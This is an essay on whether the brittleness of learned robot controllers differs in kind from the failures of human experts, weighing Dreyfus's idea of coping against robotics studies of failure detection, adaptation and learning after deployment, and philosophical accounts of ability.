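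Christensen and colleagues also point out that self-focus theories don't explain why only some performers choke, and only sometimes. If attention to movement always caused choking, athletes who regularly adjust their technique would choke far more than they do. They think a better theory would include how a performer interprets the situation, since the same final can feel like an opportunity to one athlete and a threat to another.

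Distraction theory holds that experts choke because worry uses up the attention they need for planning. *Choking Under Pressure*, a post on the Brains blog, explains that this theory runs counter to the idea that experts perform best without thinking. If the theory is right, experts must be using that attention when they perform well.

The experiments are consistent with both views. Comparing distracted golfers with golfers who attend to every step shows which condition is worse, but not that distraction is harmless. Kaplan had a very strong opponent, but one game under unusual conditions can't show that more thought wouldn't have helped him. The results for the stronger and weaker foot suggest, more narrowly, that step-by-step attention helps until a movement is well practiced and then interferes. Dreyfus could accept this, and so could Montero and Christensen and colleagues, who are mostly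 concerned with other kinds of thought. They still disagree with him about whether experts performing at their best are thinking at all.

### What human expertise tolerates

People can be experts even if some small changes cause them to make errors. Walkers swayed on a stopped sled, basketball players lost a special advantage when the basket was slightly out of place, and a familiar checkmate led chess masters to a longer win than necessary. They didn't expect these errors, but most of the errors were partial.

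Experts tolerate a change much better when they can tell that something has gone wrong. The walkers felt themselves lurch and corrected almost completely on the next attempt. People wearing prisms saw that they were missing and adapted within a few dozen throws. By contrast, the chess masters got no sign that a better move existed, and a basketball player can't easily distinguish a miss caused by a moved basket from an ordinary one. These errors can persist because the familiar response still seems to work.

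The yips are an exception to this pattern. Knoblauch could see every bad throw and had years of practice, but he still couldn't reliably correct the problem. Experts can therefore suffer a severe, lasting loss of skill even when the task and their surroundings stay the same.

We can't infer from these studies how often experts fail in everyday conditions. Most tested fewer than 40 people, and the researchers often chose the change because they expected it to cause trouble. They also didn't test the same experts on a wide range of changes, so we don't know whether someone who copes well with a moved basket would also cope well with an unfamiliar ball or a slippery floor.

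## Do robots' failures differ in kind from human experts' failures?

Robots and human experts both fail after small changes, but they might fail in different ways. The difference is one of degree if robots make the same sorts of mistakes as people, only more often or after smaller changes. It is a difference in kind if robots make mistakes that no person with a similar body, similar senses and as much practice would make. The table compares robots and human experts on five tests.

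| Test | What would count as a difference in kind | Human experts | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the failure? | Only robots fail because of things that don't matter to the task | Misleading cues, old habits, pressure | Misleading cues and old habits, but also printed patterns and extra words |
| Does performance decline or collapse? | Experts always keep part of their skill, and robots lose all of it | Usually a partial loss, though the yips can be severe | Anything from a slight decline to no success at all |
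| Does the agent register that it is failing? | A robot's failure never changes what it does next | Usually, if they can see or feel the result | Some walking controllers do, but many robot arms carry on regardless |
| How fast does it recover or relearn? | Robots never improve without outside help | Often within one to 30 attempts, occasionally never | Some walkers adjust within seconds, but most policies stop learning at deployment |
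| Whose standard makes it a failure? | Robots can't apply any standard to their own performance | Their own, often learned from others | The designer's or the user's |

### What triggers the failure, and how complete is it?

A sudden collapse is weak evidence of a difference in kind, because whether a loss looks gradual or sudden depends on how we score it. Suppose a gripper can pick up a cup from anywhere within 2 centimeters of the ideal position. If its error grows steadily from 0 to 3 centimeters, its success rate stays at 100% until the error reaches 2 centimeters, then drops to zero. Human results can look just as abrupt. All the candidate masters found the shorter checkmate when the familiar one was unavailable, but none found it when both were available.

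The triggers of failures provide better evidence. People's mistakes often come from relying on a cue that is normally accurate. Walls that appear to move usually mean that we are swaying, and the painted line on a basketball court usually marks the right distance. Some robot failures fit this pattern. In training, every robot arm in the camera image was the robot's own, so it isn't surprising that a picture of a second arm confuses a policy.

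A printed pattern under a bowl is harder to explain this way, because it gives no false information about anything a person would use to lift the bowl. It is the best candidate for a difference in kind on the trigger test.

### Does the robot register that it is failing?

Here, an agent "registers" a failure if the failure changes what the agent does next in a way that suits the problem. This is a test of behavior, so a robot could pass it without feeling anything.

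Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) do badly on this test. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, shows simulated runs in which OpenVLA and a version of π0 failed to grasp an object but still made the movement to place it. A person would normally notice the empty hand at once. According to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, touch reflexes correct a slipping grip within about 75 milliseconds, before vision could help.

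Action chunks make it hard for a policy to react this quickly. Zhang and Deng report that a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to compute a chunk, which typically lasts half a second to two seconds. A cup dropped from 1 meter hits the floor in 0.45 seconds, so it may land before the policy receives its next picture.

Even so, the network's internal activity often differs between successful and failed runs. *SAFE* recorded this activity in several VLAs and found that in failed runs, even on different tasks, it tended to end up in the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". In one run, the activity moved into this zone after the robot dropped a pot. The researchers then trained a small second network to compute a failure score from the activity, and tested it on tasks it had not been trained on. Averaged over four simulated setups, a random failed run would score higher than a random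 successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*SAFE* may be too generous in concluding that VLAs have high-level knowledge of success and failure. A dropped pot looks different from a held one, so we would expect the network's activity to change even if the policy made no use of the change. People also had to label the runs as successes or failures before the second network could learn what the activity meant.

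Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for examples of failure by monitoring two warning signs. One is internal activity that differs from the activity during training. If f is the current activity, μ its average over the training data and Σ a matrix describing how it normally varies, the score is

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For a single number instead of a whole pattern of activity, this is the squared distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. A reading three standard deviations from the average scores 9.

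The other sign is a plan that keeps changing. A policy usually predicts more actions than the robot carries out before the next prediction, so consecutive predictions overlap. If one prediction puts the gripper 30 centimeters from the wall at a certain moment and the next puts it 22 centimeters away at the same moment, the plan has changed. An occasional change is normal, so the detector raises an alarm only if the predictions keep disagreeing.

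Seligmann and colleagues tested this on π0.5 and a smaller VLA, using six real tasks and about 80 runs of each policy per task. The detector's average precision (the share of alarms that were correct, averaged across sensitivity settings) ranged from 63% to 100%, and it added at most 3 milliseconds to each computation. But it can miss failures in which the policy's activity and actions stay consistent, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. It might miss a smooth reach toward a remembered position for the same reason, and that kind of failure most suggests a lack of coping.

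An alarm by itself only prompts someone to intervene, but *ActFovea* (2026) connects detection to recovery. When the camera image doesn't fit the arm's recent movements, the system constructs a corrected image and checks the resulting actions before using them. This raised the success rate by 7.0 percentage points when the actions drifted and by 9.8 points when the images arrived late. When an old image kept repeating, which made recovery impossible, the system stopped the robot safely in every trial.

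We could reasonably count the policy and its monitor as one system. Critics could object that the monitor detects the failure and the policy doesn't, and Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, does describe such monitors as mechanisms that operate around a policy. This objection isn't very strong, because human reflexes also depend on circuits separate from those that plan a movement.

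A better objection is that a failure score doesn't show how to correct the problem. A score that rises from 0.3 to 0.8 shows that things are getting worse, but unlike the tension that Dreyfus's tennis player feels, it doesn't show whether to move left or right. *ActFovea* does choose a correction, but only for the kinds of disturbance its designers prepared for.

### Adjusting to new loads and damage

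Walking controllers do much better, because some of them adjust continuously to changes in their own bodies. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, built on rapid motor adaptation, the method that helps walking robots adjust to slippery ground. Their system estimates properties of the robot's body, such as how far each joint can move and how much the trunk weighs:

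φ̂_t = f(recent observations and actions)

a_t = π(o_t, φ̂_t)

Here φ̂_t is the estimate of the body's properties at time t, which the policy π uses along with the latest sensor readings o_t. The estimate draws on the last 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. Putting a battery on the robot's back changes how its legs respond to the same commands, so the estimated weight rises and the robot keeps its feet on the ground for longer.

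Li and colleagues tested a 15.7-kilogram four-legged robot ten times in each condition. The table compares its results with those of the same policy using a fixed description of the normal body.

| Change to the robot | Success with fixed description | Success with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Front leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| Front leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
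| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

The estimate settles in about the time a person takes to make a step, so on speed alone the robot compares well with the people who swayed on the stopped sled. But it failed half the time with a load of about a third of its own weight, which most healthy adults could carry across a room. Li and colleagues had also varied both properties in training, so the robot had already encountered these kinds of change.

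In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) tested a policy on changes that its training did not include. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy received no description of the body it was controlling. Its memory was much longer than that of most walking controllers and persisted after a fall, so what happened in one attempt could affect the next.

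When the experimenters locked a real four-legged robot's knee, it tipped forward at first but was walking on the other three legs within 2 to 3 seconds. After they removed its lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds and then began to move forward by swinging its thighs widely. They also ran the policy on a two-legged robot without ankle motors, which is very hard to balance. The robot fell on the first attempt, but by the third it was walking stably and could withstand pushes.

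Liu, Pathak and Agarwal report these cases as demonstrations, without saying how often each succeeded. In simulation, the policy averaged a score of 0.96 on ten unfamiliar robots, compared with 0.99 for policies trained separately for each robot. On the hardest of the ten, five seconds of practice raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96.

A walking robot that balances better after a fall is strong evidence against the claim that a learned controller can't respond to its own failures. It has used the fall in roughly the way that Dreyfus's intentional arc requires. The change doesn't last, though. The network's parameters stay the same, and in an example from the paper, its memory lasts at most about 18 seconds. By contrast, people who practiced with prism goggles for weeks could later switch immediately to the right way of throwing.

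Engineers have worked on recovery from damage for much longer. In 2006, Josh Bongard and colleagues built a four-legged robot that modeled its own structure by moving and sensing the results. After losing part of a leg, it used the model to find a new gait. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot, with its library of simulated gaits, came later.

Recent methods need less preparation or less help. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method that needs no prior training and restored walking within an hour in a six-legged robot that had lost the use of one or two legs. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) presents a system that starts each test of a gait wherever the last one left the robot, so nobody has to reposition it. Across 108 simulated tasks, the system led to better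 final gaits after amputations, fractures and locked joints. Testing without resets makes the comparison with humans fairer, since a person who sprains an ankle on a hike also has to adapt from wherever they are.

### Learning on the job

Most policies stop learning when engineers put the robot to work. Zhang and Deng consider this one of the main differences between robots and children, whose piano playing improves with days of practice. People also adjust to a new tool or a heavy door within minutes.

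Some robots have since begun to learn from their own work. Physical Intelligence describes a method for this in *π\*0.6* (2025). The company first trains a VLA on existing data, then lets it work on a task while people step in to correct some of its mistakes. It then trains the VLA further, guided by a learned estimate of how much better each action turned out than expected. The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

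Since then, researchers have extended this approach to groups of robots that share one policy, so a mistake by one can improve the others. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for this. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) involved 96 robots and uses no further demonstrations or corrections, but operators still reset the scene and record whether each attempt succeeded.

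Physical changes can also lead to lasting learning. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a legged robot failed every trial with a 15-kilogram load and every trial on an oily plastic sheet. Engineers collected about 30 minutes of data for each condition, used it to correct a learned model of how the robot moves, and trained the policy further inside that model. The robot then succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oily sheet.

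Robots can choose what to practice. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one skill earns a reward of 1, while two others earn a reward of 4 if both work. Each skill works 10% of the time at first, and each practice attempt adds 10 percentage points. One attempt at the single skill raises its expected reward to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, but one attempt at either skill in the pair raises the pair's expected reward to only 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08. A robot that looks one attempt ahead will therefore keep practicing the single skill. With 20 attempts, it would do better to spend nine on each of the other two and earn the reward of 4.

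Their method plans over the whole practice period. A real robot learned to start a toaster with 30 practice attempts, and to open and close a microwave to make oatmeal with 60. But the researchers specified the skills and the rewards in advance. They also point out that reinforcement learning still needs so many attempts that it is hard to use after deployment.

These systems can keep improving after deployment, though usually with human help. Zhang and Deng conclude from their survey that no such learning process yet runs without a person. Human experts also need help, as when a coach tells a tennis player what went wrong, but a player can usually see whether a serve went in and can practice alone.

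### Whose standard makes it a failure?

Human experts, like robots, can fail by standards that other people set. A barista who makes espresso for a café follows the owner's recipe, and a tennis player didn't decide how large the service box should be. But both can apply the standard themselves. If the espresso tastes burnt, the barista can throw it away before anyone complains.

Some robots can now do part of this. GPT-6 Astra detects a failed action and tries again, and Physical Intelligence's method learns to estimate how well a task is going. Robots can therefore apply a standard, so they don't differ in kind from people on this version of the test.

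Dreyfus would probably want more than this, since his standard was the agent's own satisfaction. A barista can care about the coffee, or at least about keeping the job. There is no comparable evidence that success matters to any of these robots. But the same would be true of a robot that never failed, so this doesn't distinguish robot failures from human ones.

### Firestone's case for fair comparison

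In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that we can't learn much from differences between people and machines until we allow for their different constraints. He distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Babies, for example, apparently know that objects fall but lack the motor control to show it. They drop their toys, yet in experiments they stared longer at objects that seemed to float, as if surprised.

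*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that researchers apply this distinction unevenly. They often warn that a language model's good answers may not show competence, but rarely consider that a competent model may answer badly. Judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do is a related bias, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation".

Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fairer:

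- **Give machines human limits.** Elsayed and colleagues made their computer models view images through a simulated retina, which helps explain why the altered images also influenced people.
- **Give people machine limits.** Some image networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from similar lists agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
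- **Adapt the task to each.** People recognize a small piece of a picture until it shrinks below a certain size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but they showed the same sharp drop when researchers used pieces chosen to suit networks.

A gap that remains after such adjustments is more likely to be deep. Firestone illustrates this with the task of judging whether two shapes are the same. People needed about six examples to learn one such problem, while the best of the image networks tested did no better than chance after a million. Firestone could find no superficial explanation, since the networks chose between the same two answers as people and the pictures were simple.

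One way to compare robots with human experts is to give both the same body. A person who controls a robot arm remotely has to use the same gripper, without feeling what it touches. Engineers already have many such comparisons, because operators recorded the demonstrations for behavior cloning this way. A successful demonstration shows that the arm can do the task, but not that the policy's senses are good enough, since an operator in the same room may see more than the cameras do. A fair moved-camera test would restrict the operator to the robot's own images.

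Dreyfus might not accept that the body is a superficial constraint. Firestone is interested in how the mind processes an image, so he can treat the eye as peripheral. But in Merleau-Ponty's account, feeling a cup slip is part of knowing how to hold it. If we take away a person's sense of touch to match a robot, we may remove some of the skill we meant to compare. We can still use such a test to learn whether better sensors would close the gap.

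Practice time is difficult to match too. Zhang and Deng argue that more data alone isn't enough, because policies trained on more than a million recorded movements fail at tasks that a seven-year-old can do. But a child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 30,000 hours of experience by the age of seven. If the recorded movements lasted 20 seconds each, a million of them would add up to about 5,600 hours, so the child may have had more practice than the robot. Walking controllers can have more practice than a human, since they train on thousands of simulated bodies at once.

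In comparing robots' failures with human experts' failures, the chance to relearn may matter most. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in experiments often get instructions and practice trials, while language models have to answer without either. Robot benchmarks usually start every trial with the same policy, unchanged by earlier trials.

We could match the conditions by counting only first attempts, which would make people look more brittle, as with the prism goggles. If we instead gave both sides 30 attempts, the gap would widen again, because a policy that has stopped learning will do no better on its 30th attempt than on its first. Engineers chose to stop the learning, but they can't easily resume it. Zhang and Deng warn that further training can erase what a policy has already learned, and trial and error can take a great many attempts. The inability to relearn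 quickly is therefore a real limitation of most current policies.

*Just aware enough* (2026) discusses a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed, and not by coincidence, when it "tries" under appropriate conditions. A policy that reaches for the place where a bottle used to stand fails this test, even if it succeeds whenever the bottle is there. The definition doesn't specify which conditions are appropriate, so critics and defenders of robots can still disagree about whether a moved camera should count as one.

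### Kind or degree?

The strongest case for a difference in kind combines what triggers robots' failures with the robots' failure to register their mistakes. Even when experts make a mistake without realizing it, they are usually still trying to get something right. The chess masters who missed the shorter checkmate kept looking for it and knew they hadn't found it. A policy that misses a cup and then carries nothing to the shelf shows no sign of such effort. If a printed pattern caused the miss, we also can't explain it as a sensible response to a misleading situation. The policy seems to have learned a sequence of movements that happened to fit the task, without any sense of a better or worse grip.

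Defenders can reply that human habits also persist regardless of the situation. People swayed on the sled even though they knew it had stopped. Defenders can add that engineers have used several methods to help robots recover, including long memories, monitors and practice on the job. If a robot can learn to recover through more varied training, its earlier failures look more like a beginner's than like those of an entirely different sort of thing.

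The evidence favors the defenders on learned controllers in general. A robot that starts walking again seconds after losing its lower legs has registered a problem and responded to it. The critics are right about many current VLAs, which carry on after a missed grasp when a person with normal feeling in their hands would not. These results don't show whether a robot feels a deviation, because the experiments measure only how it responds to one.

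People and current robots therefore still differ on three of the tests. Printed patterns disrupt camera-based policies for reasons that have no clear human parallel. Many robot arms fail to detect obvious mistakes, although the best walking controllers detect theirs. The largest difference is in relearning, where few robots can turn a mistake into a lasting improvement without people to judge the result or run the training.

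Many of the missing abilities exist in separate robot systems. LocoFormer adjusts within seconds, but its memory soon runs out. The fleet of 96 robots makes lasting improvements but needs operators to say what worked. GPT-6 Astra can recognize a failed action by itself but is too slow to catch a falling cup. A skilled waiter combines these abilities. When a glass begins to slip, the waiter can feel it and tighten their grip at once, see that the tray was overloaded, and carry fewer glasses the next day.

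## Does brittleness refute coping or only show that the skill is narrow?

A skilled waiter sometimes drops a tray, so someone can have an ability and still fail occasionally. But a single success isn't enough for having an ability. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, imagines a novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube while blindfolded and balancing on one leg. Nobody would say the novice can do this in the way other people can read Urdu or play the saxophone. To decide whether a brittle robot has an ability, we need to know how reliably it has to succeed, and in which situations.

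### Habits and intelligent capacities

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle divides what people acquire through practice into habits and intelligent capacities. Someone acting from habit copies their previous performance, whereas someone using an intelligent capacity adjusts each performance in light of earlier ones. Ryle thinks that adults walk along a pavement by habit, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests footholds, tries not to repeat mistakes and keeps using whatever works. A recruit can learn to shoulder a rifle by repetition, but learning to shoot well takes training that also develops judgment.

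A habit is a tendency to respond in one way, much as brittle glass shatters when struck, whereas an intelligent capacity takes many forms. Ryle points out that Jane Austen had to show her heroine's particular kind of pride through many different actions, words and feelings, because no one standard reaction could convey it.

So we can't tell a habit from an intelligent capacity by watching a single performance. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye once may have been lucky. A skilled marksman could get close again in a stronger wind, at a different range or with a moving target, and if his second shot missed, the next few would probably land closer. No one sign is conclusive, but Ryle thinks a modest variety of performances is usually enough to tell.

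By this standard, the arm that closed its gripper where a bottle used to stand had something like a habit. Walking controllers that change their gait under a new load look more like Ryle's marksman adjusting for the wind. Few robots yet resemble the marksman whose shots get closer to the target, because most policies respond the same way no matter how often they miss.

One of Ryle's other signs works less well for robots. He says a careful driver who has not foreseen a runaway donkey is still ready for one, and that this readiness shows in how the driver handles the controls even when nothing is happening. But behavior cloning copies how people handle controls, so an arm might slow down near the edge of a shelf because its demonstrators did, without being any more ready to deal with a slipping cup.

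Ryle and Dreyfus agree that acting skillfully is not a matter of thinking of a rule and then applying it. But they would classify some everyday activities differently, since Dreyfus counts routine actions such as brushing one's teeth as coping. Dreyfus seems to have the better case. Even a distracted pedestrian steps over a puddle, so in ordinary walking each step is not just a copy of the last. So a routine task doesn't count against a robot, as long as the robot adjusts how it does the task.

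### Ability as success across possible situations

Many philosophers now define ability by what an agent would do in a range of possible situations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of Romy Jaster's definition, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. This explains why a good golfer who misses an easy putt can still putt, since she would sink most putts like it.

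It is unclear whether a robot intends anything, but this may not matter much. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, argues that people often exercise abilities without intending to, as when they scratch their nose while thinking, or make the small movements that keep a bicycle upright on a wet road. Dreyfus would agree. For a robot, we can consider the situations in which someone gives it the task, and calculate its overall reliability as

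R = Σ w_i · s_i

where s_i is its success rate in situation i, and w_i is how much that situation counts. The weights add up to 1, and a situation outside the relevant range has a weight of zero.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa analyzes competence in a similar way but separates three things that success depends on. Gómez Alonso (2021) describes them in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* as the agent's innermost competence (seat), current condition (shape) and surroundings (situation). A good driver who is sleepy or slightly drunk still has the innermost competence but is in poor shape to use it. A good driver in a hurricane is in a bad situation, and we don't expect anyone to drive well there, because we judge competence relative to a range of normal circumstances.

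In a robot arm, the trained policy would be the seat, the condition of the camera and motors would be the shape, and the lamps, table and cup would be the situation. An arm whose camera has been bumped a few centimeters still gets clear pictures of the cup, so it is like someone driving a borrowed car with the driver's seat slightly too high. We expect a good driver to manage that, which weakens the argument that the arm is like the drunk driver, with its competence intact but temporarily unusable. Sosa's distinctions help to locate the problem, but we still have to decide which conditions are normal.

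### One record, two verdicts

Suppose we test an arm that puts cups on a shelf, with 20 trials under each of six changes. The results are invented.

| Change | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Cup in a new place on the bench | 19 |
| Dimmer lamp | 18 |
| Cup of a different color | 17 |
| Camera moved a few centimeters | 5 |
| Table slightly higher | 4 |
| Arm starting from a different pose | 3 |

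Suppose an arm counts as skilled if it succeeds at least 80% of the time. The arm is skilled if the relevant range includes only the first three changes, since it succeeds in 54 of those 60 trials (90%). It is unskilled if the range includes all six, weighted equally, because its total is then 66 of 120 (55%).

Different weights can reverse the verdict again, even though the arm's behavior hasn't changed. Suppose the last three changes make up only 2% of the conditions the arm meets at work. Its reliability is then 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 89%, so it is skilled even across the wider range.

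### What could fix the range?

If we judged a robot's skill in the conditions where it normally works, its owner could make it more skilled by bolting down the camera and marking the cup's place with tape. Sosa discusses a similar problem in an interview with Richard Marshall (2016), *The Virtue Epistemologists*. An archer who shot only when the target was a foot away would be very reliable, but Sosa calls this an "unimpressive competence" because it has so little breadth.

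Judging robots by the conditions that people can handle would favor the critics, because those conditions include the changes people handle well and leave out many they handle badly. Sosa suggests that our evolution as a species gives us a shared minimum standard for ordinary human knowledge, but robots have no species, and another species' standard can mislead. People would seem hardly able to smell if we judged them by a rabbit's standard. Judging a robot by the conditions in its training data would favor the other side, because a machine that replayed one recorded movement would count as skilled in the one situation it was built for.

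Gómez Alonso observes that a community's interests help determine which conditions we have in mind when we speak of a competence, but that this is a fact about our language and doesn't change the competence itself. A factory with a fixed bench and a café with a crowded counter could reasonably disagree about whether the same robot arm is competent. Their judgments are useful for deciding whether to buy the arm, but not for deciding whether it copes.

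Kikkert describes the ability more precisely. If John can swim a mile and Jane can swim a mile in very cold water, they have different abilities, and different situations are relevant to each ability. Likewise, our arm could have the ability to shelve cups with the camera in its usual place but not after someone has moved it. The two verdicts then don't contradict each other. The drawback is that almost any machine can do something under a sufficiently exact description, so having an ability becomes much less of an achievement.

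A better approach is to ask how the robot succeeds within a range that both sides accept. Kikkert points out that anyone can roll lower than six with a fair die most of the time. The chance is 83%, which would pass our 80% test, but nobody has any control over the result. A learner driver, by contrast, may have real control when she parks in a quiet street, so that she would still have succeeded if the gap or the angle had been slightly different, even though she couldn't park in most other places.

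Kikkert requires success in all of the very nearest situations, not just most, because small risks add up. A translator who has a 99% chance of getting each sentence right, independently of the others, has only a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right. But this requirement is too strict for sport, where professional basketball players miss a quarter of their free throws. It is more reasonable to require that the agent's success depend on adjusting to small differences. Mayr and Vetter similarly argue in *Adaptive abilities* that philosophers have concentrated on whether agents succeed and neglected how they adapt while exercising an ability.

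We could test for this by sliding the cup 2 centimeters while the gripper is reaching for it. If the arm follows the cup, it has some control, even if its range is narrow. If it continues to the cup's old position, its earlier successes depended on the cup staying still. Critics and defenders can accept this test without agreeing on how wide the range should be. Following the cup is also close to what Dreyfus means by moving toward a better grip. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, though, because a simple tracking device could also follow a cup.

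### Brittleness as a refutation

Someone who thinks brittleness refutes coping could draw on Ryle to argue that coping has to be flexible, that brittle robots are not, and that their apparent skill is therefore only a set of habits. This is the boldest claim about the evidence among the four positions considered here.

Brittleness is convincing evidence against some particular abilities. An arm that reaches for a bottle that isn't there evidently hasn't learned to find bottles, however many it has picked up. A policy that fetches the soup when told to fetch the tomato sauce hasn't learned to follow that instruction. Both failures reveal how the robot produced its earlier successes.

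The argument from brittleness is much less convincing as a claim about everything a robot does. People who walked onto a stopped sled swayed because of a habit they had just acquired, and we don't conclude that they couldn't walk. A failure outside the normal range may leave an ability intact. Philosophers often compare this to a glass packed in styrofoam, which is still fragile even though it won't break when struck. To refute coping in general, critics would have to show that brittle robots also fail to adjust under the conditions they handle well, and some walking robots clearly do adjust there.

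### Real but narrow skill

On the narrow-skill view, a brittle robot can genuinely cope within its range. The learner driver has some skill at parking, and even Sosa's timid archer has some competence. Human experts can be narrow too. The archers and basketball players who were unusually accurate at 70 meters and at the free-throw line, respectively, owed part of their skill to practicing at one distance.

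The view that brittleness only shows a skill to be narrow fits the mixed record of robots well. A walking robot might deal smoothly with an unexpected load but be helpless on a ladder. This view also explains why more varied training often helps, since we would expect practice in more situations to widen a skill.

If defenders of the narrow-skill view redefine a skill's range to fit whatever a robot can do, no result could show that the robot lacks skill. They therefore need to say in advance what the robot must do inside that range. The sliding cup provides one such test, since an arm that ignored the cup's movement would lack even a narrow skill at grasping it.

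### Dreyfus's objection: fixed features and first steps

Dreyfus (2007) raises a deeper objection to narrow coping in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*. His main target is the work of Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who in the 1980s built mobile robots that kept checking their sensors instead of planning from an internal model of the world. Dreyfus considered this an important advance. But he objected that the robots, which he compared to ants, responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn, so they never had to determine what mattered in a changing situation.

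Dreyfus had made a similar complaint about the "micro-worlds" of the 1960s and early 1970s, artificial settings in which programmers decided beforehand which few features could be relevant. The researchers expected to extend their methods to everyday life, but Dreyfus says no successful follow-ups appeared. He also criticized Pengi, a program that played a video game about kicking blocks of ice. When a block came close, a rule determined the program's response. Dreyfus thought this involved neither skill nor learning.

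Applied to a modern robot arm, the objection is that engineers have already done the hard part by choosing the bench, the objects and the tasks, which leaves little else that could matter. People constantly have to notice what has become relevant. Dreyfus's example is a teacher who ignores the chalk dust in the corner of a classroom but opens a window when the room gets too warm. If coping consists in this kind of responsiveness, succeeding in a setting that never requires it is not coping, even to a small degree.

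Adding more settings would not necessarily help either. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that any early success is progress toward the final goal. Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward flight to the moon. Hubert Dreyfus's example was Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett planned after Brooks's insect-like machines. Cog was supposed to speak, handle objects and explore, but Dreyfus says the project achieved none of its goals and the robot ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that they had been making progress and blamed a shortage of graduate students.

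The first-step fallacy is to treat success at a narrow task as a guarantee of broader skill. Pointing it out doesn't refute the claim that a robot has the narrow skill. Someone can credit a robot with real skill at shelving cups and have no opinion about whether the same methods will ever produce a good waiter.

The part about micro-worlds is harder to answer, but coping can't be impossible wherever the possibilities are limited in advance. The rules of chess determine which features of the board can matter, yet Dreyfus used chess masters as examples of expertise. He might reply that chess masters live in a wider world and would notice if the building caught fire. That distinguishes them from a chess program, but it doesn't seem to be what makes their chess skillful.

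The remaining objection is that a robot responds to fixed features. Learning partly answers this, but most policies stop learning at deployment. After that, what they treat as relevant changes only if engineers retrain them. In this respect, many robot arms are still more like Brooks's robots than like a person.

### Do animals cope?

Dreyfus applied the idea of coping to animals as well as people. In the 2007 paper, he sets aside the kinds of meaning that only humans have and concentrates on what we share with animals. He describes people and animals alike as seeking a more secure grip on their surroundings, and his most detailed example is one of Freeman's rabbits.

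Freeman reported that when a rabbit learned a new smell, its patterns of brain activity for all the other smells shifted too. Dreyfus takes this as a model of how an experience could change what everything else means to an animal.

He adds reinforcement learning to Freeman's model to explain how a hungry rabbit gets to its carrot. Through repeated experience, the rabbit learns which movements to make and how much reward to expect. If it can't reach the carrot and the expected reward suddenly drops, its brain switches to a different approach, such as dragging the carrot. This is fairly close to how engineers train a robot, except that the rabbit keeps using its expectations while it acts. Once training was over, ANYmal's engineers discarded the network that predicted reward.

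Animal skills can be brittle too. In 1908, the psychologists Harvey Carr and John Watson trained rats thoroughly on a maze, then shortened one of its corridors. The rats ran straight into the end wall. They had learned how far to run, much as some robot arms learn where to reach. If rats generally cope with their surroundings, as Dreyfus's account of animals suggests, then coping is compatible with occasional failures of this kind.

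A single action can also be partly responsive and partly fixed. In 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She draws it back with her beak, moving the beak from side to side to keep the egg from slipping. If someone removes the egg midway, the sideways corrections stop, but she usually keeps drawing her empty beak back to the nest. A robot arm that keeps moving toward a shelf after losing its cup looks very similar. To tell whether its action was also partly responsive, we would need to know whether it was making corrections while it still held the cup.

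Dreyfus rejected Dennett's apparent assumption that human intelligence lies on a continuum with that of insects, and he meant the comparison between Brooks's robots and ants as a criticism. The important difference between his ants and his rabbits is whether they learn from experience, not how many situations they can handle. A rabbit's experience changes what it responds to, but he thinks an ant-like robot's responses are fixed. This supports the idea that coping can be narrow, but not that it can be rigid.

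The rabbit also raises a problem for another of Dreyfus's requirements. At the end of the paper, he argues that a machine could learn to act intelligently in our world only if it had a model of a body very like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains. A rabbit copes without such a model, so having one can't be a condition for coping as such, though it could still be a condition for coping as people do. Dreyfus could also insist that a coping system must have some needs of its own, and his example relies heavily on the rabbit's hunger.

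### Degrees of coping

If coping comes in degrees, we don't have to draw a line between narrow skill and no skill. Many dispositions come in degrees. Gómez Alonso notes that two people may be equally likely to get angry in one situation, though only one is irascible, because we judge irascibility across many situations. We could judge coping the same way and use brittleness to measure how much of it a robot has.

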